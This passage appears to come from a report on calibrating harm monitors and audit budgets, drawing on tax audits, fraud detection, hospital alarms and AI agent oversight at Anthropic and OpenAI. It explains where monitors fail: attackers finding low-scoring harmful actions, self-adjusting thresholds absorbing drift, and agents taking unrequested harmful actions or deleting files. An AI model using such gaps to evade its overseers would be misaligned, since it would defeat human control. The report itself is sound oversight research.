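The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these methods. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, power was close to 100%. On the red-teaming conversations, which Llama Guard scored without such training, no method reached 80%. In the mathematics experiment, Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the step-scoring model with the probability that Mistral itself gave to its least likely word in each step, which needs no separate scoring model. At a false positive rate of about 30%, power fell from over 90% to around 50% for all four monitors. Calibration can keep a poor monitor's false alarms under the limit, but the monitor will still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch.

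These experiments also used high limits. The comparison of signals covered limits from 5% to 50%, and even 5% would allow 50,000 false flags a day in the running example.

### How much data a low limit needs

Suppose a tester runs *n* harmless cases and sees no false alarms. If the true rate were ε, the chance of that would be (1 − ε)^*n*. The tester can claim a rate below ε with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%, which requires

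*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − ε)

or roughly 3/ε.

| Claimed false positive rate | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| below 0.05% | 5,990 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 |

These sample sizes are minimums because they assume no false alarms. To have none, the operator must set the threshold at or above the highest harmless score in the sample, where recall may be poor. Allowing one false alarm raises the number of cases needed to claim a false alarm rate below 0.05% from about 6,000 to about 9,500.

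The cases must also be independent. Gao tried to calibrate a monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 for a web-browsing agent, using only 23 independent harmless tasks. Even a 10% limit on the false positive rate requires 29. No threshold qualified, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and Gao declined to report this as a false positive rate of zero. Scoring more steps of the same 23 tasks would not have helped, since steps from one task tend to resemble each other.

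Harmless cases are easy to collect when violations are rare. In the running example, 6,000 randomly chosen sessions contain 0.6 harmful ones on average. The operator can check the few with the highest scores by hand and assume the rest are harmless.

Harmful cases are harder to collect, since finding 59 by random sampling would mean labelling about 590,000 sessions. Most developers use staged attacks instead, which may not resemble real ones. Estimates of recall are therefore much rougher than estimates of the false positive rate. In another of Gao's tests, a monitor caught 20 of 38 harmful cases (53%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 69%).

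The same scarcity means that limiting misses leads to many false alarms. Tong and colleagues predicted state-led mass killings from historical data with only 60 onsets in 6,365 records. They suggested a 20% limit on misses, at 90% confidence, for users willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

More data does not help if some harmful cases look almost harmless. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) applied conformal risk control to the miss rate of two image detectors. Limiting misses to 5% produced false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images. With a 1% limit, one scoring rule produced false alarms on about 20% of harmless images. That rule ignored small objects, and in some images the only sign of fire was small and distant, so the threshold had to drop almost to zero to catch those fires.

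### What breaks the guarantee

Both guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration sample. When traffic changes, the false positive rate can change a great deal. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one set of classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions in a broad exam-style test and 26% in a harder, specialist one. A company that calibrated on students' questions and then signed up research chemists would far exceed its limit. In the same paper, larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives.

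Even when a single benchmark is carefully split into calibration and test sets, a monitor can exceed its false-alarm limit on the test set. Gao calibrated a monitor to a 10% limit with 95% confidence, and it then flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 19%. If the two sets had been alike, a result this bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%. The limit also applies only to the average over all traffic. In one of Gao's monitors, both false alarms at the 5% setting came from tasks in the workplace chat tool Slack. The false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14% among the Slack tasks, though the Slack figure is based on very few cases.

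An upgraded monitor needs a new threshold because its scores may mean something different. The two fire detectors needed thresholds of 0.28 and 0.42 to meet the same 5% limit on misses. For monitors built on language models, *Dear Algo* (2026) argues that a validation result applies only to the whole instrument as tested, including the model version, the prompt, the rating scale and the threshold. Rewording the prompt alone makes the old calibration out of date.

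Probes can also become less reliable when developers update the model being monitored. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. A probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests after Duan compressed the model's numbers to save memory, but in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Duan repaired every probe selected for repair by realigning the activations, without new labels. Realignment restores the ranking of cases, but an operator should still check the threshold.

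Tied scores can also make a target error rate impossible to hit. Suppose 300 of 10,000 harmless sessions share a rating of 95 and none scores higher. Flagging ratings of 95 and above gives a false positive rate of 3%, while flagging only ratings above 95 gives a rate of zero and may catch nothing, so no threshold gives 1%. Flagging only scores strictly above the cut-off preserves the guarantee, and Gao corrected the audit's code to do this, although no result changed. Ties may also explain why the single threshold did so badly in the question-answering test by Sadhuka and colleagues, where its false alarm rate was 12% when the limit allowed 40%.

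Language model ratings often tie, and they can also change when the model rates the same response again. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate each response ten times and found that at least 20% of ratings differed from the most common rating for that response. A session near the cut-off could therefore be flagged on one run and passed on the next. The calibration sample has to include this randomness, so the operator should not average repeated ratings during calibration unless the live system also does.

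Adversaries deliberately break the assumption by looking for harmful actions that score low. The false positive limit may still hold, because the harmless users have not changed, while recall falls sharply without any visible sign.

### Recalibration and shadow running

Repeating the calibration on recent traffic corrects for drift. A sensible operator does this after every change to the monitor or the monitored model, and whenever the number of flags changes unexpectedly. In the running example, the middle threshold should produce about 1,070 flags a day. If it produces 2,000, either harmless traffic has changed or an attack is under way. The operator needs to label some of the flags to find out which before raising the threshold, because a higher threshold could hide an attack.

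Some systems do this automatically. They raise the threshold a little after each alarm and lower it slightly after each quiet case, so that the alarm rate stays near a target. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works out what this costs. If *q* is the threshold, *e* is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate and η is the step size, the update is

new *q* = *q* + η × (*e* − α)

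Suppose the target alarm rate is 1%, the step size is 0.01, and some harmful change raises every score by 0.5. The monitor will produce about 0.5/0.01 = 50 extra alarms in total, however long the harm continues. By then the threshold has also risen by 0.5, and the alarm rate is back at 1%. If the scores instead rise by the same amount evenly over 100,000 cases, the alarm rate is 1.05%, which nobody would notice. Atarmla also proves a more general limit. A monitor that must tolerate harmless drift up to a certain speed cannot guarantee to detect harmful drift up to twice that speed, whatever rule it uses. An operator should therefore recalibrate on cases that someone has checked, because a steady alarm rate is not evidence that the monitor still works.

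Before a new monitor or threshold goes live, the operator can run it in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic and records what it would have flagged but triggers nothing. This measures the false positive rate with little labeling. Staff need to label only the flags, then divide the number of false ones by the total number of sessions, which works because almost all traffic is harmless. In the example, one day in shadow mode would produce about 1,000 false flags out of a million sessions, giving a far more precise estimate than any calibration sample of 10,000. Staff would learn little about recall, because nobody checks the sessions that the monitor passed.

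*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small deployment of a monitor that looked for fabricated content in the daily output of an AI agent system. The first shadow run exposed a systematic false positive, which Wu fixed, and the next 26 days passed without another. Wu had written down the criteria for going live before reading the shadow data, so that the wish to launch could not influence them. The live monitor then flagged nothing in 12 days, so Wu reported its precision as undefined and did not count the lack of flags as a success.

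That caution was justified because, in offline tests, the monitor had caught all six examples of known failures but none of four new kinds. During development, Wu had also found that the code connecting the monitor to the live system was doing nothing and giving no error message. To tell whether a monitor that raises no flags is working, an operator can regularly insert known harmful test cases and check that each one is flagged.

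## Spending a fixed audit budget

A threshold chosen from costs or error limits can produce more flags than the staff have time to review. Many operators therefore rank cases by suspicion score instead and audit from the top until the day's capacity runs out. This is called top-k auditing, where k is the number of audits the team can complete. The cut-off is the score of the last case they audit.

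In the running example of a million sessions a day, a team that can audit about 1,070 sessions a day would cover the same sessions that the middle threshold flags, including 70 of the 100 harmful ones. If one reviewer handles 50 sessions a day, that takes 21 or 22 people. Three reviewers could audit 150 sessions, roughly the number the strict threshold flags, and would find about 40 of the harmful ones. Matching the loose threshold would take about 200 reviewers.

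Researchers call the precision and recall of such a list precision at k and recall at k, which here are 6.5% and 70%. With 100 harmful sessions a day, even a perfect monitor could not exceed 9.3% precision, so low precision may reflect the size of the budget rather than the quality of the monitor. Research on overseeing untrusted AI agents often reports recall at k as the share of attacks caught at a small fixed audit rate.

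### When suspicious cases surge

Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 harmful sessions a day, with scores spread like those of the existing harmful ones. At the middle threshold, the monitor now raises about 1,770 flags a day, but the team can audit only 1,070. After a week, 4,900 flags are waiting, which is more than four days' work. If the team audits flags in order of arrival, it examines each one days late, and about 465 of the sessions it audits each day are harmful.

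Under top-k auditing, the cut-off rises instead. The team audits the 1,070 highest-scoring sessions on the day they happen, and at least 580 of them are harmful. Recall still falls, from 70% to a little over 50%, so up to 520 harmful sessions a day go unexamined. The workload stays the same during the attack, so the operator has to watch the cut-off score to notice the change.

Top-k auditing wastes effort on quiet days. If all the harmful sessions stopped, the team would still open 1,070 sessions, all from innocent users. An operator can prevent this by setting a minimum score and auditing no session below it, even when the team has time to spare.

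Strict top-k auditing also can't start until all the day's cases are in. A team that can't wait can keep a live queue in which reviewers always open the highest-scoring unreviewed case. Low-scoring cases drop out unaudited after a day or two.

### Ranking by harm prevented per unit of cost

Ranking cases by their probability of harm is only right if they all have the same stakes and take the same time to audit. A 2% chance of a $10,000 loss is an expected loss of $200, while a 30% chance of a $100 loss is an expected loss of $30. If both audits would take the same time and prevent the whole loss, the first case should be audited first, even though it is less likely to be harmful.

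Now suppose the first audit takes two hours and the second takes ten minutes. The first prevents $100 of expected loss per hour and the second prevents $180, so the order reverses. In general, the operator should rank cases by

(*p* × *L* × *s*) / *c*

where *p* is the probability of harm, *L* is the loss if the case is harmful, *s* is the share of that loss an audit can still prevent, and *c* is the cost of the audit. If a team spends time on a case with a low ratio while one with a higher ratio goes unexamined, it could prevent more harm by moving that time to the second case. The ranking is only exactly optimal if the team can split an audit into parts, but this hardly matters when one audit is a tiny part of the budget.

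The same calculation shows how large the budget should be. Suppose an audit in the running example costs $10 of a reviewer's time and prevents half of the $2,000 loss when the session is harmful. Going from the strict threshold's 140 audits a day to 1,070 costs $9,300 more a day and saves $30,000. Going from 1,070 to about 10,090 costs about $90,000 more and saves only $20,000. Of these three budgets, the company should choose 1,070 audits a day.

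The ranking is only as good as the estimates of loss. If the loss from one kind of harm is disputed and possibly enormous, cases of that kind can fill the top of the list. A company that can't settle the dispute could reserve part of the budget for each kind of harm and rank cases within each kind.

### Assigning cases to analysts

Reviewers differ in skill, so it also matters who gets each case (the section on human reviewers covers their mistakes). Alves, Leitão and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a system called DeCCaF for this problem (*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, 2024).

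DeCCaF has three parts. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. A second estimates the probability that a particular analyst would judge that case correctly, and it can learn this from records in which only one analyst saw each case. A solver then distributes a whole batch of cases among the analysts and the first model to maximize the expected number of correct decisions, with more serious mistakes counting for more. Each analyst has a fixed capacity, since the system could otherwise send every case to the best analyst.

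The test used a public dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. In each of six scenarios, nine simulated analysts made errors according to a formula that depended on the application's details. DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, where a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrong rejection, the cost per 100 cases was 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with an earlier method and 3.40 with DeCCaF.

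DeCCaF clearly beat the earlier method in five scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. Wrong rejections carried the smallest penalty in that scenario, and the model of the analysts predicted which of their decisions would be right less well than guessing. Real analysts get tired and change their habits, so they are probably harder to model than a formula.

### How the US tax agency chooses whom to audit

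Tax audits are the best-documented case of top-k auditing. In the mid-2010s, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 1 in 200 individual returns. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes how the IRS selected returns that claim refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Rules first flagged suspicious returns, such as one claiming a child whom custody records place in another household. A model then gave each flagged return a risk score, and the IRS audited from the highest score down until it had filled its planned workload.

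A return's score depended partly on how many rules it had triggered, but a return could sometimes trigger all the same rules as another, plus more, and still score lower. Some of the risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

#### Race and the choice of target

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it doesn't record race and its selection is largely automatic. They studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. Their result is a range because they had to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods.

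Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low incomes. The IRS's main program for auditing them looked for wrongly claimed credits rather than all underpaid tax. To see whether this choice mattered, Elzayn and colleagues used randomly selected returns that the IRS had examined almost line by line. They trained one model to predict wrongly claimed credits and another to predict total underpaid tax, then used each model to select the same share of EITC claimants for audit. They also calculated what would happen if the IRS knew the true amounts in advance.

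| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpaid tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| True total underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

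Changing the target reversed the gap and uncovered more unpaid tax. The largest underpayments came from people with business income who reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Black taxpayers' returns more often had errors about which children the taxpayer could claim. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that differences in marriage rates contribute, because taxpayers cannot claim an unmarried partner's child.

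The target doesn't explain the whole gap. Selecting audits by predicted overclaims produced a wider gap than selecting by true overclaims, so errors in the predictions also fell unevenly. One possible source is the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims, which were missing the father's details more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

#### Whether tax is owed, or how much

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared two targets across the whole population: the probability that a taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200, and the expected underpayment. They trained models on random audits from 2010 to 2014 and used each model to select the top 0.644% of returns, the average audit rate in those years.

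A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted very accurately whether people had underpaid. Only 3.5% of its audits found nothing (a precision at k of 96.5%), but it recovered just $3.1 billion a year and selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. Small errors by people on middle incomes were easier to predict than large ones by the rich. When the same kind of model predicted the amount underpaid instead, 23% of its audits found nothing (a precision at k of 77%), but it recovered $10.2 billion and selected more people with high incomes.

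The researchers also tried adding fairness constraints without changing the target. One constraint, equal recall across income groups, cut revenue from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion. Changing the target moved audits toward higher incomes and raised revenue.

#### What an audit costs

Predicting the amount also made the audits more expensive, costing $0.5 billion a year instead of $0.08 billion. The IRS checks most credit claims by letter, while wealthier people's returns often need a trained examiner. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of auditing an EITC return at $23.09, or $369.70 if the return included substantial business income.

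Black and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a budget of $125 million instead of a fixed number of audits. Ranking returns by predicted amount alone recovered $2.2 billion. Ranking them by predicted amount per dollar of audit cost, the value-per-cost rule from earlier in this section, recovered $21.1 billion, but nearly all of the audits then fell on people with lower incomes.

The $21.1 billion is probably too high. The simulation combined the underpayments found in thorough random audits with the cost of ordinary audits, but a cheap letter would not find everything that a line-by-line examination does. The calculation also left out the burden on taxpayers, who may wait months for a refund they need for rent. Letters are cheap partly because the IRS chooses to treat a missing reply as evidence that the claim was wrong.

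Among EITC claimants alone, the trade-off was milder. Elzayn and colleagues found that targeting total underpaid tax would raise the cost of those audits nearly tenfold, but the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. With a fixed staff, the IRS would have to audit fewer of these returns.

#### What has changed since

The IRS cut audits of the earned income tax credit by 53% between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to Fox Rothschild's *IRS Increased Audits of High Income Individuals During FY2024* (2025), a law firm's summary of a government inspection. The IRS also planned nearly 2.5 times as many audits of people with incomes above $400,000 as it had started in an average year from 2019 to 2023. In 2024 it replaced its old scoring model for credit claims. GAO reports that in a pilot, the new model chose largely different returns, and fewer of its audits ended without a change.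 But GAO also found that many of its audits ended because the taxpayer didn't reply or sent too little evidence.

It is unclear whether the racial gap has narrowed. TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, found in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the agency had no results yet and had set no measurable goals for reducing the gap. GAO had made six recommendations, including that the IRS report how often audits find nothing, excluding audits that went unanswered. GAO still lists all six as open, with replies from the IRS dated January 2025.

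The audit budget has since shrunk. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. Cohn's *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (2026) reports that the share of refundable credits the IRS paid out improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. Fewer audits may have contributed to that rise, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

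The IRS is now trying to make some investigations cheaper. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) relays an official's account of a pilot in which an AI agent works on the later stages of possible fraud cases, after existing models have flagged the returns. If such tools cut the cost of complex audits, ranking audits by value per cost would be less skewed toward low-income taxpayers.

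### Learning only from audited cases

An operator learns the truth only about the cases it audits. This is the selective labels problem, and it distorts both the measurement and the training of a monitor. In the running example, auditors confirm 70 harmful sessions a day and never examine the other 30. Because the monitor's scores influence which sessions are audited, they also influence what it learns when it is retrained. If the developers treat unaudited sessions as harmless, they teach the monitor that those 30 are good behaviour. If they leave unaudited sessions out, the monitor gets no examples of the kinds of harm it already misses.

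Audit verdicts can be wrong too. In fiscal years 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of the audits selected by the IRS's main system for credit claims ended without a reply from the taxpayer. The IRS recorded these audits as having found an error, then used past results to plan new ones. GAO warned that this could steer audits towards people who don't answer letters, whether or not they have done anything wrong. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. IRS officials said earlier studies did not suggest that many of the taxpayers who didn't reply were entitled to the credit, but accepted that some probably were.

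Verdicts also arrive late. Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2022) found in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* that a real card-fraud system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days, partly because there were too few investigators. A monitor trained on these verdicts will therefore have little data on a fraud that began yesterday, and its developers should not count last week's unconfirmed payments as legitimate.

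The delay does allow more evidence to arrive. In the same data, more than 90% of compromised cards had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model that used the payments after a suspicious one as well as those before it. On a dataset of over 30 million payments, it detected fraud better than a similar model that used only the earlier payments. An operator should therefore keep rescoring the queue, since a case that ranked 2,000th in the morning may deserve an audit by the afternoon.

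### Random audits

Random audits avoid the selective labels problem because the monitor's scores don't affect which cases are chosen. The IRS runs a research program that examines about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, sampling some groups more heavily than others. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people underpay nationally and to train one of its main risk models. Elzayn and colleagues needed these audits to compare targets, because ordinary audits could not show what the IRS would have found on the returns it didn't audit.

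The drawback is that random audits find less and disturb more innocent people. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS on a way to make the same audits serve both purposes. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much underpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. A formula turns the predictions into weights, with a setting that controls how strongly the weights favour high predictions.
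3. The method sorts the returns into groups with similar weights.
4. It repeatedly picks a group at random, with high-weight groups more likely to come up, and then picks a return at random within that group.
5. After the audits, it divides each result by the probability that the method would select that return.

The last step corrects for the uneven selection. If a return had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, it stands for 50 returns like it. Writing *r* for the underpaid tax found on a return, *q* for its probability of selection and *N* for the number of returns, the estimated average is

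(1/*N*) × the sum of *r*/*q* over all audited returns

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, as long as every return has some chance of selection. Plain top-k auditing doesn't meet that condition because it never selects returns below the cut-off.

Henderson and colleagues simulated the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the results a year late. They ran the simulation on 20 random subsets of the data.

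| Selection method | Underpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Top-k by predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Top-k with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher yield | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
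| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The new method found about 5% less tax than top-k auditing, a difference within the margin of error. It nearly removed the bias, but its estimates varied far more from run to run. On these figures, a single top-k estimate would usually be closer to the truth, because its steady error of 16% is smaller than the new method's random error of 31%. The new method is better when an agency averages its estimates over several years, because averaging reduces random error but not a constant bias. An agency also can't tell how large that bias is without some random audits.

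The simulation's conditions also favored top-k auditing. The budget covered up to 6% of the available returns, about ten times the real audit rate, and those returns came from a random sample. Henderson and colleagues caution that pure top-k selection may explore too little in a larger population.

### Finding rare harms that the monitor missed

Random audits work for tax because underpayment is common. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation, nearly half of the randomly chosen returns had an error of at least $200. In the running example, the 1,070 daily audits leave 30 harmful sessions among about 999,000 unexamined ones. Auditing another 1,000 of those at random each day would find 0.03 harmful sessions a day on average, or about one a month.

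If 1,000 random audits of unflagged sessions found no harmful ones, the operator could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of unflagged sessions are harmful. That still allows for about 3,000 missed harmful sessions a day, so the monitor's recall could be 70% or 2%. Random audits of this size can reveal a high rate of missed harmful sessions, but they can't measure a low one. They may also deter some people from misbehaving.

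Score-stratified sampling makes better use of the same 1,000 audits. The operator divides the unflagged sessions into bands by score and samples the higher bands more heavily. In the running example, about 9,000 sessions lie between the loose and middle thresholds, and 20 of the 30 missed harmful sessions are among them. If the operator audits 900 sessions in this band, a tenth of the total, it finds two harmful ones a day on average, and each counts as ten in the estimate. After a month, with about 60 found, the estimate for this band has a standard error of about 13%.

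The remaining 100 daily audits go to the 990,000 sessions with the lowest scores, which include the last ten harmful ones. After a month these audits will almost certainly have found nothing, and the operator can conclude only that this band contains fewer than about 1,000 missed harmful sessions a day. Each audited session represents about 9,900 sessions, so finding a single harmful one would make the estimate jump. Stratified sampling therefore works well for harms that the monitor scores as somewhat suspicious and badly for harms that it scores as completely normal.

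An operator with no spare reviewers could move the 100 lowest-ranked of the 1,070 daily audits to sessions just below the middle threshold. This would lose at most about three detections a day, because only about 3% of the sessions between the strict and middle thresholds are harmful, and the lowest-scoring ones should be the least likely to be harmful. The moved audits would find six or seven harmful sessions a month that the monitor missed. That prevents little harm for the number of audits, but it gives the developers examples of the kind of harm the monitor tends to miss.

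For harms that get very low scores, the operator can measure recall by planting test cases, the same kind used to check whether a silent monitor is working, and counting how many reach an audit. The base rate doesn't affect this estimate, because staff already know which cases are harmful. If 70 of 100 planted cases reach an audit, recall for that kind of case is between about 60% and 79%, with 95% confidence. Random audits would need to cover millions of sessions for a comparable estimate.

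Planted cases use up audit capacity. If 70 reach reviewers in a day, they take about 7% of the audits in the example. Staff who want to test only the monitor can compare each planted case's score with that day's cut-off and remove the case before anyone opens it.

Like any result from staged attacks, this one holds only for real cases that resemble them. Nobody can plant a kind of harm they haven't thought of, so it makes sense to keep a few purely random audits even if they find nothing for months.

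## What human reviewers do with flags

The calculations so far have assumed that a reviewer who opens a harmful session recognises it. In practice reviewers make mistakes, so an audit is a second imperfect test. The number of harmful cases that a system catches is

harmful cases × the monitor's recall × the reviewers' recall

where the reviewers' recall is the share of true flags that they recognise as harmful.

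Suppose that reviewers in the running example recognise 90% of true flags at the middle threshold. The monitor flags 70 of the day's 100 harmful sessions, and the reviewers catch 63 of them. The loose threshold flags 90 harmful sessions but raises the total from about 1,070 flags to about 10,090. The same 22 reviewers now have about one minute for each flag instead of ten. If their recall falls to 50%, they catch only 45 harmful sessions, fewer than at the middle threshold. They would catch more than 63 only if their recall stayed above 70%.

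Reviewers also confirm some false flags. If they confirm 2% of them, they act against about 20 innocent users a day at the middle threshold and 200 at the loose one. The share of confirmed cases that are harmful drops from 76% to 18%.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

These reviewer figures are invented, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how often people notice a dangerous action among routine ones. Claude Code is a coding agent that, in manual mode, asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different.

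The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier behind auto mode, which approves or blocks commands for the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain only part of the testers' low refusal rate, since they missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

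The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. If either one had been enough to stop a command, recall would have been 89.6%, barely better than the classifier alone. If a command had stopped only when the classifier blocked it and the person refused it, as when a person must confirm a monitor's flag, recall would have been 13%. Reviewers who see only flags would probably do better, because they see fewer cases and know that each one looked suspicious.

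In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them, and this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may also reject a plan because they want something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem with prompts approval fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

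Anthropic was studying its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to read each prompt than an engineer whose production database is at risk. Anthropic also gave no false positive rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier can reach high recall by blocking too much. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain part of the decline over a session.

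Data from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

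### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff also ignore alarms, even though the stakes are high. Devices in adult intensive care raise about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% of alarms need no action, according to earlier research summarised in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), one nurse admitted to silencing a familiar patient's repeated alarm without checking it. Another described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm. The patient survived but did not recover well.

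The usual explanation for ignored alerts is that people get used to them or have too much work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both ideas on the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The data covered three and a half years and about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of these reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the roughly 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

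Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given one. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, was associated with a further 10% drop. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder.

These figures imply that extra reminders can reduce the total number clinicians accept. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. With 4.2 reminders and a 30% lower acceptance rate, the number accepted per visit would fall by about 8%. This is the same effect as in the invented example, where a looser threshold caught less. But the figures come from comparing clinicians with one another, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of correct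 decisions, because clinicians often have good reasons to override a reminder.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no steady decline in how often clinicians accepted them. An earlier study they cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, so fatigue may build up over an hour of similar prompts and fade by the next day. If so, giving reviewers breaks and varied work would help, but redesigning the alerts every few months would do little.

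### When real flags are rare

Even a rested reviewer tends to miss a larger share of real problems when few flags are real. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in people searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Anthropic's experiment was an extreme case, because each tester's whole session contained only one planted danger.

The effect is partly a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose a reviewer notices something 50 times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones. At the middle threshold, where 6.5% of flags are real, this evidence raises the probability of harm to 78%. At the loose threshold, where 0.9% are real, it raises it to only 31%. A reviewer who confirms a flag only when harm is more likely than not would therefore catch a harmful session with this evidence at the middle threshold but dismiss it at the loose one.

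That standard is far too strict in the running example, where the break-even probability for a block was 0.25%. The reviewer should block both sessions. Asking reviewers "Is this a violation?" can therefore lead them to the wrong decision. An operator can instead tell them how much evidence justifies each action.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's reviewers get very few flags from its internal coding agents. When the company described this monitoring in March 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. It read everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about seven a day. A small team can read that many carefully, but a threshold strict enough to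 produce so few alerts may also miss a lot.

This review happens after the fact, and an agent can run many commands in 30 minutes, so reviewers may only be able to limit further damage. In its system card for the later Astra model, quoted in the commentary *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI similarly describes the main value of monitoring large public deployments as making misbehaviour more visible, and relies mainly on the model's own alignment to prevent harm.

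One critic objected that flagging every incident that employees reported, as this monitor did, is an easy test to pass. If employees had reported ten incidents at random from all those that occurred, and the monitor had caught all ten, OpenAI could have claimed a recall of at least 74% with 95% confidence. But the reports aren't a random sample, because employees notice conspicuous incidents, such as deleted files, which a monitor is also likely to catch. The monitor could miss quieter violations that employees also miss and still flag every reported incident.

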